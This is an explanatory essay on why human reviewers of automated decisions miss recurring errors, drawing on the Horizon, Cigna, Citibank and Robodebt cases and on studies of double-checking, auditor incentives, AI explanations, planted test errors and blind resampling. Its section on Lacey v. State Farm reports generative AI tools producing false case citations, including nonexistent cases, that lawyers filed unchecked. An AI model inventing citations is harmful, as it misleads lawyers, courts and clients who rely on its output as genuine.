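The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists Horizon's faults and the years in which branches experienced them. One fault is named after the branch at Dalmellington in Scotland. If the screen did not move on after a clerk recorded a cash delivery, each further press of Enter recorded the delivery again. An £8,000 delivery could appear four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu later found 112 duplicate entries at 88 branches over about five years. People had corrected nearly all of them individually at the time, but the fault remained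 in the software.

A subpostmaster could print lists of transactions, but these came from Horizon too. Fujitsu held the detailed records and the log of known errors, and its staff could alter branch data remotely. Many subpostmasters said the helpline told them nobody else was having the problem. Each saw only their own unexplained shortfall, and the organisations that could have compared branches insisted the system was reliable.

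Around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that its Horizon computer system had contained bugs, errors and defects. The subpostmasters had to prove this even though the Post Office controlled most of the evidence.

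A public inquiry went further, concluding that Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors, as quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*. The conclusion appeared in a July 2025 volume that focused on the harm to victims and on compensation. A year later, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026), by the inquiry's chair, was still reporting progress on the rest of its report.

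### Claims denied in batches

Reviewers may have access to the right records and not open them. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program compared the code for each treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay and flagged mismatches for denial. Former Cigna doctors said reviewers signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files.

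Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 15,000 hours at three minutes each. At the faster rate, a doctor could confirm that the program had produced a list, but could not examine whether an unusual patient had needed the treatment.

Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it helped the company pay routine claims faster. Cigna also said the program did not keep anyone from getting care, because the review took place after treatment. That timing matters for patients' health, but it does not show whether the denials were right, and patients could still be left with the bill.

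The reported speed is strong evidence of rubber-stamp review, but it does not show how many denials were wrong. A doctor could sign a correct denial in a second if Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses was right. But if the list left out a diagnosis that justified the treatment, every patient with that diagnosis would receive the same wrong denial. Cigna could learn of the omission from appeals, but ProPublica reported that the company expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

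Patients brought a class action in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of it to proceed. The judge considered whether the patients had a valid legal claim and did not determine how many denials were wrong.

### Three approvals for one payment

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them almost $900 million, most of it Citibank's own money.

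A New York federal court's 2021 judgment on the payment explains the mistake. Citibank's software could make this interest payment only if staff entered the loan as fully repaid and sent the principal to an internal account. To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to set three fields. A contractor set only one, a second contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three people thought that setting the one field was enough.

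Citibank had segregated the duties properly, since nobody could both enter the payment and approve it. None of the three seems to have approved it without looking. They all looked at the same screen and misunderstood it in the same way, so this was a common-cause failure among people. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have agreed with them.

The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not state the amount. The approvers expected the interest to leave, so the warning gave them no reason to stop. A program that compared the outgoing total with the interest due would have found that the total was more than a hundred times too large.

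Staff discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A federal court ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022.

Citibank's error involved only one payment, but it belongs with the others because it came from a misunderstanding that would have produced the same result every time these three people handled such a payment. Citibank noticed quickly because the loss was its own and the sum was enormous. If the mistake had sent a few extra dollars to each of many customers, it might have continued for years.

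### A brief that nobody checked

Two law firms represented the plaintiff in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawsuit in California. A lawyer at one firm used several generative AI tools to outline a brief, including citations of earlier cases. Lawyers at the other firm put the material into the brief. They did not know that AI had produced it, and did not ask. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing the brief.

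A special master handling evidence disputes for the court described this failure in a May 2025 order. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The special master had at first found the arguments persuasive, and discovered the problem only by trying to look up the cases.

Involving a second firm did not provide another check. The lawyers who received the outline could reasonably expect a colleague to have done the legal research, and the lawyer who sent it could expect them to check what they filed. Each firm had competent people with full authority to change the text and easy access to the case reports.

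When the special master asked about two citations, the lawyers removed them and refiled the brief, which still contained other errors from the AI. They had dealt only with the citations they were asked about and had not investigated what caused the errors. The special master ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

Looking up each citation in a legal database would have exposed the false ones in less than a day. Lawyers elsewhere have made the same mistake, as the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's headline *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* shows.

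### Which of these systems were AI

Only the law firms' tools were AI in the current sense. The district court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", because it followed decision rules that people had written. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission as saying that Robodebt's automation was "extremely rigid" and would continue unchanged until people changed the rules. Horizon was accounting software, and Citibank's system carried out the instructions its users had entered. Cigna denies that its program used AI.

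The lessons about checks can still apply to AI because most of these failures did not depend on how the software worked internally. Michigan's investigators used the same averaging rule as the program, so they would have confirmed the same mistakes if a language model had applied the rule. Robodebt continued after people had found the fault because the department did not act on their findings. A company could have the same problem if its clerks correct an AI's output but its managers never see the corrections.

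AI differs from fixed rules in ways that could make it easier or harder to check. A fixed rule gives the same output for the same input, so once people understand the fault, they can search for every affected case. A language model may misread one invoice and correctly read another that looks almost identical, which makes the affected cases harder to list. People can also read a written rule and object to it, as the Australian lawyers did, but nobody can tell how a language model will behave by reading its code. On the other hand, an AI that could read payslips might have detected irregular earnings that Robodebt's rules did not account for.

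### What the cases have in common

| Case and process | Error | Checks, and what reviewers could see | Duration | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS: unemployment fraud | Counted silence as fraud and averaged quarterly wages | Investigators used the same rules and wage data; few claimants appealed | October 2013 to August 2015 | Claimants and their advocates, then government auditors |
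| Robodebt: welfare debts | Averaged earnings over fortnights | Little staff review; tribunals saw individual cases and did not publish most rulings | July 2015 to November 2019 | Government lawyers before launch, then tribunals and claimants |
| Horizon: branch accounts | Software bugs created false shortfalls | Auditors compared cash with Horizon's own figures; branches had no separate record | Wrongful prosecutions from 1999 to 2015 | Subpostmasters |
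| Cigna: medical claims | Number of wrong denials unknown | Doctors reportedly signed batches without opening files | Reported figures cover two months of 2022 | Journalists and former employees |
| Citibank: loan payment | Staff misunderstood which fields to set | Three people approved the same screen | One payment, discovered the next day | Citibank's staff |
| *Lacey*: legal brief | AI produced false citations | Two firms could look up the cases, but neither did | One brief and its corrected version | The special master |

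In the three cases that lasted for years, the people harmed did much to expose the fault. They knew something the system did not record, such as when they had worked or that they had not taken any money. But they often had to overcome a demand for payment, a missed deadline or a criminal charge before anyone examined their evidence.

Inquiries do not show how often routine reviewers find recurring errors, because they investigate failures, usually ones that caused great harm to people who could organise, sue or attract the press. Suppose 100 organisations have a similar fault. Reviewers at 90 of them report it within a month and get it fixed, and the other ten organisations end up in court. Someone who studied only the ten court cases would find that review had failed every time, although it had worked at the other 90.

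Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows that averaging was unlawful can pick the one important legal opinion out of thousands of documents, but an official at the time may have received it along with many warnings that proved groundless. This is a weak excuse for Robodebt, where tribunals repeated the warning in hundreds of decisions, but it could be a fair one in other cases.

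Michigan came closest to measuring the effect of human review, because the state re-examined every unappealed fraud finding from the period. But it did not re-examine the cases of people whom investigators had cleared, so nobody knows how many wrong accusations the investigators stopped.

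## Tests of ways to make reviewers check for themselves

Many of the reviewers in those inquiries had the power to disagree, and some had access to the right records. Researchers have tested several ways to get such reviewers to check for themselves. Some of the best tests involved no AI and took place on hospital wards and among pollution auditors in India.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

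A company can hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. The clerk would open the PDF, type in the tax, and only then see whether the AI's figure matched.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, people who saw no AI suggestions made fewer mistakes on the questions the AI got wrong than people in any of the groups that saw them. The wrong suggestions had therefore misled some people who would otherwise have answered correctly. A clerk who answers before seeing the AI's figure should avoid being misled at that stage, though the figure could still mislead them once it appears.

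It is less clear what happens once reviewers see the AI's advice. *First Impressions* (2026) notes that many experiments on AI advice ask people for a judgement, show them more information, and then ask again. This is a good way to measure how far advice moves people, but if everyone answers first, the experiment cannot show whether answering first helps. Testing that would require letting a randomly chosen group see the advice from the start. People may also give up a correct answer once the AI disagrees. *First Impressions* cites research in which people followed AI advice that conflicted with their own assessment, even when this hurt them.

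A company can guard against this by having a program compare the two figures and send every disagreement to a second person. Suppose the AI gets the tax wrong on 50 of 1,000 invoices. The clerk mistypes or misreads 4% of the 1,000, independently of the AI, and never enters the same wrong figure as the AI. The program will then flag all 50 of the AI's errors, plus 38 invoices on which the AI was right and the clerk was wrong. The second person checks 88 invoices instead of 1,000.

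The clerk still has to work out the tax on every invoice, which takes 50 hours at three minutes each, so the company may want to use this design only for a sample or for its largest payments. The design also fails if the clerk and the AI misread a new layout in the same way, because their figures will agree.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have decades of experience with a similar idea. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent double-check, each nurse separately confirms details such as the drug and the dose. In a primed double-check, one nurse says something that may influence the other's answer, such as "That's ten milligrams, isn't it?"

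*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, compared independent double-checks with checks by one nurse. Pairs drawn from 82 nurses at two children's hospitals worked through two-hour simulations with planted errors. Each pair used both methods, in random order.

| Share of errors detected | One nurse | Two nurses, independently |
|---|---|---|
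| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Nurses with less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The second check reduced the share of missed errors by about a third, from 33.7% to 22.3%. If the two nurses had missed errors independently, and each had been as good as a nurse working alone, they would both have missed only 11.4% of the errors. Some errors were probably hard for everyone, and the less experienced nurses also seem to have tried less hard in pairs, an effect psychologists call social loafing. They detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The decline in their row of the table was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that a second check helped them.

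An independent double-check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The trial's main outcomes, errors detected and time taken, do not show whether pairs also questioned more correct doses. The researchers concluded that independent double-checking may be unsuitable as a universal rule.

Independent checks may hardly ever happen on real wards. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of those 3,563 and an independent check for 1% (36 doses). Counting only whether a second nurse took part would therefore show almost full compliance with the policy.

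The required double-checks were not associated with significantly fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were consistent with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. The estimate is imprecise partly because nurses rarely skipped a required check, which left few doses without one for comparison. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

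Other studies help explain why primed checks find so little. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when two nurses did their double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the step that was wrong but did not recognise the mistake. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double-check.

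*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called primed checking "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This reasoning is sensible only if someone checked properly on Wednesday; otherwise, it lets a wrong dose through every day. A clerk can reason the same way about a supplier whose invoices always look alike.

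The evidence for double-checking of any kind is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, an earlier review, found insufficient evidence that two checkers are better than one. Only three of its studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found that training, reminders and barcode systems could get nurses to double-check more often, although few studies had evaluated this well. Involving a second nurse does not make the check independent, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work.

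A clerk who opens a completed AI entry is doing a primed check, because the expected answer is already on the screen. The hospital results are a good reason to doubt such reviews, although nobody has shown that a clerk primed by software behaves like a nurse primed by a colleague. The 2026 trial is also a reason not to expect too much from independent checks. It had no primed group, so its results can't separate the benefit of independence from the benefit of having a second nurse.

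### Who chooses and pays the checker

Making checkers look harder will not help if they would rather not report what they see. Two nurses checking a dose at a bedside both want the patient to get the right one, but some checkers have a reason not to find errors.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system for two years. They studied 473 factories near the state's two largest cities and put about half, chosen at random, under new rules:

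- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

The repeat measurements are a form of re-performance. The colleges also took them at some factories under the old rules, without telling the auditors, so the researchers could compare the pollution auditors reported with the pollution the colleges measured in both groups. This was their result for airborne particles.

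| Readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had evidently written down a number just below the limit, perhaps without measuring anything, since the usual price of an audit would not have covered the measurements.

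Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat measurements did. The new rules cut this gap by about 80%, to around 5 points. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out how much they really polluted.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported higher pollution when a factory was not their paying customer, so better auditors don't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that the terms auditors work under can matter more than who the auditors are.

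Honest audits were more expensive, with the central fund paying 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, compared with about 24,000 under the old rules. The repeat measurements cost extra. The 29-point gap is the false reports of compliance minus any false alarms, so it does not show how often auditors wrongly reported a compliant factory as non-compliant.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not determine how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because repeat measurements do little if an auditor has to please the factory to be rehired, and a higher fee does little if nobody checks the work. The trial involved one regulator and mostly textile factories, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply elsewhere.

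The closest parallel in a company using AI is a vendor that picks and pays the firm that validates its model. A similar conflict arises when a manager's bonus depends on a project and the manager appoints its reviewers. The trial's results apply less to a clerk who has no reason to hide errors but fails to notice them. An auditor in Gujarat could learn the truth by taking a measurement, but a clerk who sees only the AI's fields will not find the missing 160 in tax, however the clerk is paid.

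### Persuasive reasons and pointers to evidence

An AI can give a clerk a persuasive reason to approve a payment, such as "This is a regular supplier and the amount is consistent with earlier orders, so payment is appropriate." The clerk can judge whether the reason sounds right, but has nothing to compare it with. The AI can also point the clerk to evidence, for example by highlighting the line on the PDF from which it took the tax. The clerk can then check the tax against a source that someone other than the AI produced.

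In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI's persuasive reasons affect reviewers. They asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 entries to a competition for health projects. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the choice it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding the AI's written reasons made evaluators follow it more, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the reasons led evaluators to reject more projects that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The reasons also reduced "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly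 rejecting the AI's advice.

The study's 2025 abstract reports that both AI groups did better than people working alone, but the later version that Wright quotes reports an improvement only from the bare recommendations. The study also used the panel's opinion as its standard, and nobody yet knows which projects will succeed.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which the correct answers were known. In it, 320 people predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three groups also saw an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

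None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People who read the neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. In an analysis not planned in advance, explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. The extremely persuasive style did not increase agreement further, but it made people slower.

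*AI Knows Best?* compared the two kinds of help more directly. Written reasoning significantly increased the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect.

The most encouraging result comes from work for a Los Angeles court. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check that the creditor has met the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted the request and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused.

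They then built an assistant that recommends whether each requirement is satisfied. An AI model first selects quotes and tables from the case files. A program looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. After this check, the model writes its recommendation, with links that open the relevant page.

In a trial, 66 law students reviewed twelve cases each, with or without the assistant. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across requirements and 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds instead of 49. They also rejected fewer sound requests in two of the three categories.

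| Kind of defect | Defective requests caught, without and with AI | Sound requests rejected, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Court should refuse the request | 73% → 82% | 18% → 9% |
| Court should reduce the amount | 61% → 94% | 7% → 9% |
| Creditor should correct the paperwork | 86% → 89% | 31% → 18% |

The catch rates in the first two rows are based on few cases. The increase from 73% to 82% means students caught nine of the eleven defective requests instead of eight. Accuracy improved most on requirements that meant searching many pages for a specific fact, such as the date of the last payment. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some that students without it would have avoided.

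The time limit may have exaggerated the benefit. After ten minutes on a case, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so slower reviewers may have missed defects because they ran out of time. But the students had more time than court staff, and a checklist that the court does not normally use, so the assistant might help more in a real court. Experienced staff might also use the assistant differently.

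The trial does not show that the citations caused the improvement, because no group used the assistant without them. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so students could have improved just by following it. But students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, which suggests they did some checking of their own. Worledge and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting cut the time for a task by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries brought neither benefit.

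Showing reviewers an AI's reasons, and not just evidence, sometimes helps them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test. Those who saw an AI's written explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 60% for the AI alone. They still left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected. The explanations may have helped here because a logic question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so an explanation also directs readers to the relevant part of the question.

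Evidence does not always help either. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that the quality of people's estimates did not differ significantly whether they saw recommendations, evidence, both or neither. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, calls for experiments that compare people working alone with people who get only a prediction, a prediction linked to evidence, or a system that can decline to answer. Such a trial could separate the effect of the evidence from that of the recommendation.

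A pointer also shows only that a passage exists, not that it is the right one, and a better experiment would not change this. If the AI highlights the 40 beside the first item on the invoice, a clerk may see the four other tax amounts below it, or may simply confirm that 40 is on the page. The court assistant retrieved either four or ten pages for each question from files that averaged 55 pages, so a user who read only the cited passages would not notice a page it had failed to retrieve. Because the AI chooses where the reviewer looks, review with citations is still not an independent control. It makes checking faster, and a company could use the time saved for checks that start from the source.

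### Effort and accountability

Some remedies try to make the reviewer think harder about the information, without changing the information itself. In a study of diabetes prediction cited by *First Impressions*, AI explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. In a comparison of prompts and warnings for users of language models, cited by Marusich and colleagues, a permanent disclaimer tended to improve people's judgement of when to rely on the model. Other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions.

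Slowing people down is not enough by itself. In the visual search experiments, forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets. The developers who missed silent defects had often run extra checks, but the wrong ones. A clerk who has to wait ten seconds before the "approve" button works may still not open the PDF.

A company could require reviewers to give a reason for every approval as well as every rejection. None of the experiments described here tested this, but people in the emissions experiment made fewer corrections when rejecting an answer took extra work.

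The kind of reason a reviewer must give also matters. A clerk can copy "amount matches purchase order" from the AI's explanation into a text box. If the clerk instead has to type the five tax amounts from the PDF to approve the invoice, a program can add them up and compare the total with the AI's figure of 40. This takes longer, but it produces evidence that someone can check.

Accountability means that reviewers answer for whether their decisions were right. In the second year in Gujarat, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Duflo and colleagues found signs that this improved reporting further, but they did not randomize the bonus separately. In the emissions experiment, a small bonus made no meaningful difference. The payments in Gujarat were far larger, and the auditors there already knew how to do the work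 well.

Paying for the wrong result can make people avoid information. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could see an AI's predictions of whether borrowers would repay. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profitable advice. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. The explanations showed what the AI was doing across many borrowers, so they would have exposed a recurring fault, but the bonus gave participants a reason to avoid them.

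Motivating reviewers to check properly also becomes more expensive as the AI improves, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. For example, suppose checking an invoice properly takes effort that a clerk values at £1.50 and finds 80% of errors, and the company pays a bonus for each error found. If 5% of invoices are wrong, a check finds 0.04 errors on average, so the bonus has to exceed £37.50 to make checking worthwhile for the clerk. If only 0.5% are wrong, it has to exceed £375.

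With a bonus that large, clerks would stop more correct invoices if the company paid for errors caught and charged nothing for false alarms. Paying for accuracy avoids this, but someone must know the right answers. The engineering colleges in Gujarat supplied them by repeating a fifth of the measurements. A company could similarly have someone rework a random sample of approved invoices, or plant test cases.

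It also needs to be clear who is answerable. The less experienced nurses did worse as first checkers, perhaps because they knew someone else would check after them. A clerk who believes that the AI has already checked an invoice and that a supervisor will check it again may feel that little depends on their own check.

### Fewer and weightier decisions

All of these remedies except the pointers to evidence make each review take longer, and even the pointers may not save enough time. The company with 200 hours of checking to do each month and only 120 hours of clerks' time would still need 148 hours if pointers saved as much time as they did in the court study. It has to give its clerks fewer decisions to check or accept hurried reviews.

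The ward study gives some support for asking for checks less often. Policy left double-checking optional for 1,577 of the doses, and nurses chose to do it for about a quarter of them. The doses they double-checked had 29% lower odds of an error than the other optional doses, and their errors tended to be less serious. Required checks showed no clear benefit. Nurses may examine a medicine more carefully when they have decided for themselves that it needs double-checking.

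However, nobody assigned the optional checks at random, so the nurses who asked for a colleague's help may already have been more careful or less busy. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless recommend reserving required double-checks for higher-risk situations and giving nurses the staff and time to do them. Their review found that nurses skip checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, a lack of colleagues to help, or a belief that the risk is low.

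Claude Code users also reject plans far more often than single actions. Neither finding comes from the experiment a company would need, in which some reviewers get many small approvals and others get a few large ones containing the same errors.

Reviewing only the more important decisions can let errors in the others go unnoticed. If the company reviews only payments above 10,000, for example, a fault in small invoices can continue for years. If the AI selects the risky cases, it will leave out those where it is wrong but confident. The company can also check a small random sample of the remaining invoices, but a clerk who finds nothing in it for months will get as bored as before.

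A company can also combine some small approvals into one decision about their common cause. When a supplier changes its invoice layout, the system could hold the first invoice and ask a clerk to mark which figures are the net amount, the tax and the total. A program would apply that answer to later invoices with the same layout. The clerk makes one decision in ten minutes, with the PDF open, instead of glancing at 200 invoices over a year. Checking all 200 properly, at three minutes each, would take ten hours.

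This directs the reviewer's attention to the source of a recurring error, but it also repeats any mistake the clerk makes. If the clerk marks the 40 as the total tax, all 200 invoices will be wrong, whereas a clerk who checked them one by one would have had 200 chances to notice. Because so much depends on that decision, there is good reason to have a second person mark the page without seeing the first person's answer.

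## How to measure live review and find recurring errors

After a company changes how its clerks review invoices, it has to find out whether they catch more errors. Nobody already knows which of this month's invoices contain errors, so the company has to determine that itself for some of them.

### What an approval rate can hide

Suppose the AI gets 970 of 1,000 invoices right, and two clerks each review all 1,000.

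| | First clerk | Second clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices stopped | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Correct invoices stopped | 0 of 970 | 29 of 970 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The second clerk could have got this result by stopping 30 invoices at random. If a manager finds 97% suspiciously high and asks for more rejections, the clerk can reject more invoices without reading them.

In its checklist, the EDPS suggests measuring the error detection rate, how often reviewers override the system, and how often they disagree with one another. Disagreements are easy to record. If two clerks separately review the same 1,000 invoices and reach different decisions on 50, they have made at least 50 mistakes between them. Agreement is much weaker evidence that their decisions are correct, because both may have missed the same errors.

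### Planted errors at airports

When a company plants an error, it already knows the right answer. Airports have the longest experience with this method. Screeners who check X-ray images of baggage almost never see a real bomb, so they get little practice and no feedback on what they miss. Threat image projection is software that inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then records whether the screener reports it. The US aviation regulator had a test plan for it by December 1995 (Fobes and McAnulty, 1995, *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*).

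At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose scores fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Screeners at the European airport in that study caught 88% of the projected threats.

The researchers then had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. After an adjustment for the number of missed threats in the sample, they considered 34% of the images unrealistic. Some weapons appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay in plain view where no terrorist would put them. The screeners considered 65% of the images with a threat among loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a threat inside a bag.

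Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how often screeners would catch real threats. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because people who do well on projected images also do well on a separate certification test. A company could likewise use planted errors to compare two screen designs, or this month with last month, without assuming that its clerks catch the same share of real errors.

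Organisations can also undermine a test that they want to pass. In October 2001 the US transport department's inspector general told Congress that, in the programme's early years, the regulator had no internal controls over the threat-image software on some machines, and that the airlines and screening companies running them had compromised the programme's integrity (Mead, 2001, *Deployment and Use of Security Technology*). The regulator was planning to certify those screening companies partly on their scores.

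Fifteen years later, GAO's *Aviation Security* found a different weakness in covert tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. Local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, organised these tests. When a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse. TSA officials suspected that screeners had recognised some of the local testers, and staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers the screeners did not know. The gap later narrowed, which the TSA attributed to better communication with the local organisers.

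An accounts department has the same problem if a supervisor writes the planted invoices and the clerks learn to recognise the supervisor's favourite supplier. Someone outside the team should write the invoices, and code should remove every planted invoice before the payment run, whether or not a clerk catches it.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The catch rate also depends on how hard the planted errors are to spot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers scientific papers with planted errors of graded severity. Nearly all the reviewers caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. A company could therefore raise its catch rate by planting easier errors.

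Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five AI models on 100 short pieces of code with planted bugs and 50 real code changes in which developers had fixed bugs. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bugs found with the share of comments that were right. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

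Much of this gap comes from other differences between the two sets. A typical planted case was 5 lines long and a typical real one 117, and the models did far worse on long changes of any kind. A program also marked every line that developers had changed in the fix as the location of a bug, although some of those changes may have been tidying up. The same model scored 0.364 on a separate set of real code changes for which people had written down the problems. That is less than half its score on planted bugs, but well over five times its score on the other set of real ones.

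These studies tested AI reviewers, so the gap may be larger or smaller for clerks. But the cause could easily be the same, because a person who invents an error usually changes one figure in an otherwise tidy document.

A company can reduce the problem by planting copies of errors it has found in its own invoices. Litvak suggests that benchmark results should ideally be weighted by how common each kind of error is in a random sample of real work. Suppose a clerk catches 95% of misread digits and 20% of misread tax layouts. If the company plants equal numbers of each, the clerk's catch rate on planted errors is 57.5%. But if nine in ten real errors are misread layouts, the clerk catches only 27.5% of real errors. Reporting a separate catch rate for each kind of error is safer. A company can't plant copies of errors it has never found, so it needs another method for those.

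### Reworking a random sample blind

One way to measure live review is to re-perform a random sample of real cases, including ones that the AI never flagged and a clerk approved. The work is blind if the person doing it sees neither the AI's answer nor the clerk's decision.

Tuberculosis laboratories check their work this way. A technician examines each slide for bacteria under a microscope, and a controller later rereads a sample of slides without knowing the first result. In *External quality assessment of AFB smear microscopy performances and its associated factors*, a study of private health facilities in Addis Ababa, controllers reread 283 slides and agreed with the laboratories on 274, or 97%. But the laboratories had missed 7 of the 45 slides that the controllers read as positive, about one in six. The controllers would have found none of these misses if they had reread only the slides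 that the laboratories reported as positive.

Controllers make mistakes too. In *The Quality of Sputum Smear Microscopy in Public-Private Mix Directly Observed Treatment*, a study from another part of Ethiopia, researchers drew slides from the laboratories' log books and sent every disagreement to a second controller. Rechecking also depends on keeping the evidence. In Addis Ababa, 19 of the 33 laboratories had stored no slides, so nobody could recheck their work.

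With such a sample, a company can estimate its catch rate. Suppose clerks correct 40 of a month's 10,000 invoices, all of them rightly, and approve the other 9,960. A colleague re-performs 300 of the approved invoices and finds 3 wrong. At that rate, about 100 wrong invoices got through, so the clerks caught 40 of 140, or 29%. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% range for the share of approved invoices that are wrong runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the catch rate could be from 12% to 66%. The company can narrow the range by combining several months of samples, as long as the AI and the review process have not changed.

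Even if *k* randomly chosen invoices are all correct, the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*k*. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses this rule to work out when a company can safely stop checking. If a full check takes 3 minutes and a missed error takes 300 minutes to fix, checking is worthwhile only when more than 1% of invoices are wrong. The company would need about 300 correct invoices to show that its error rate is below 1%, and it would have to start counting again after a change of model.

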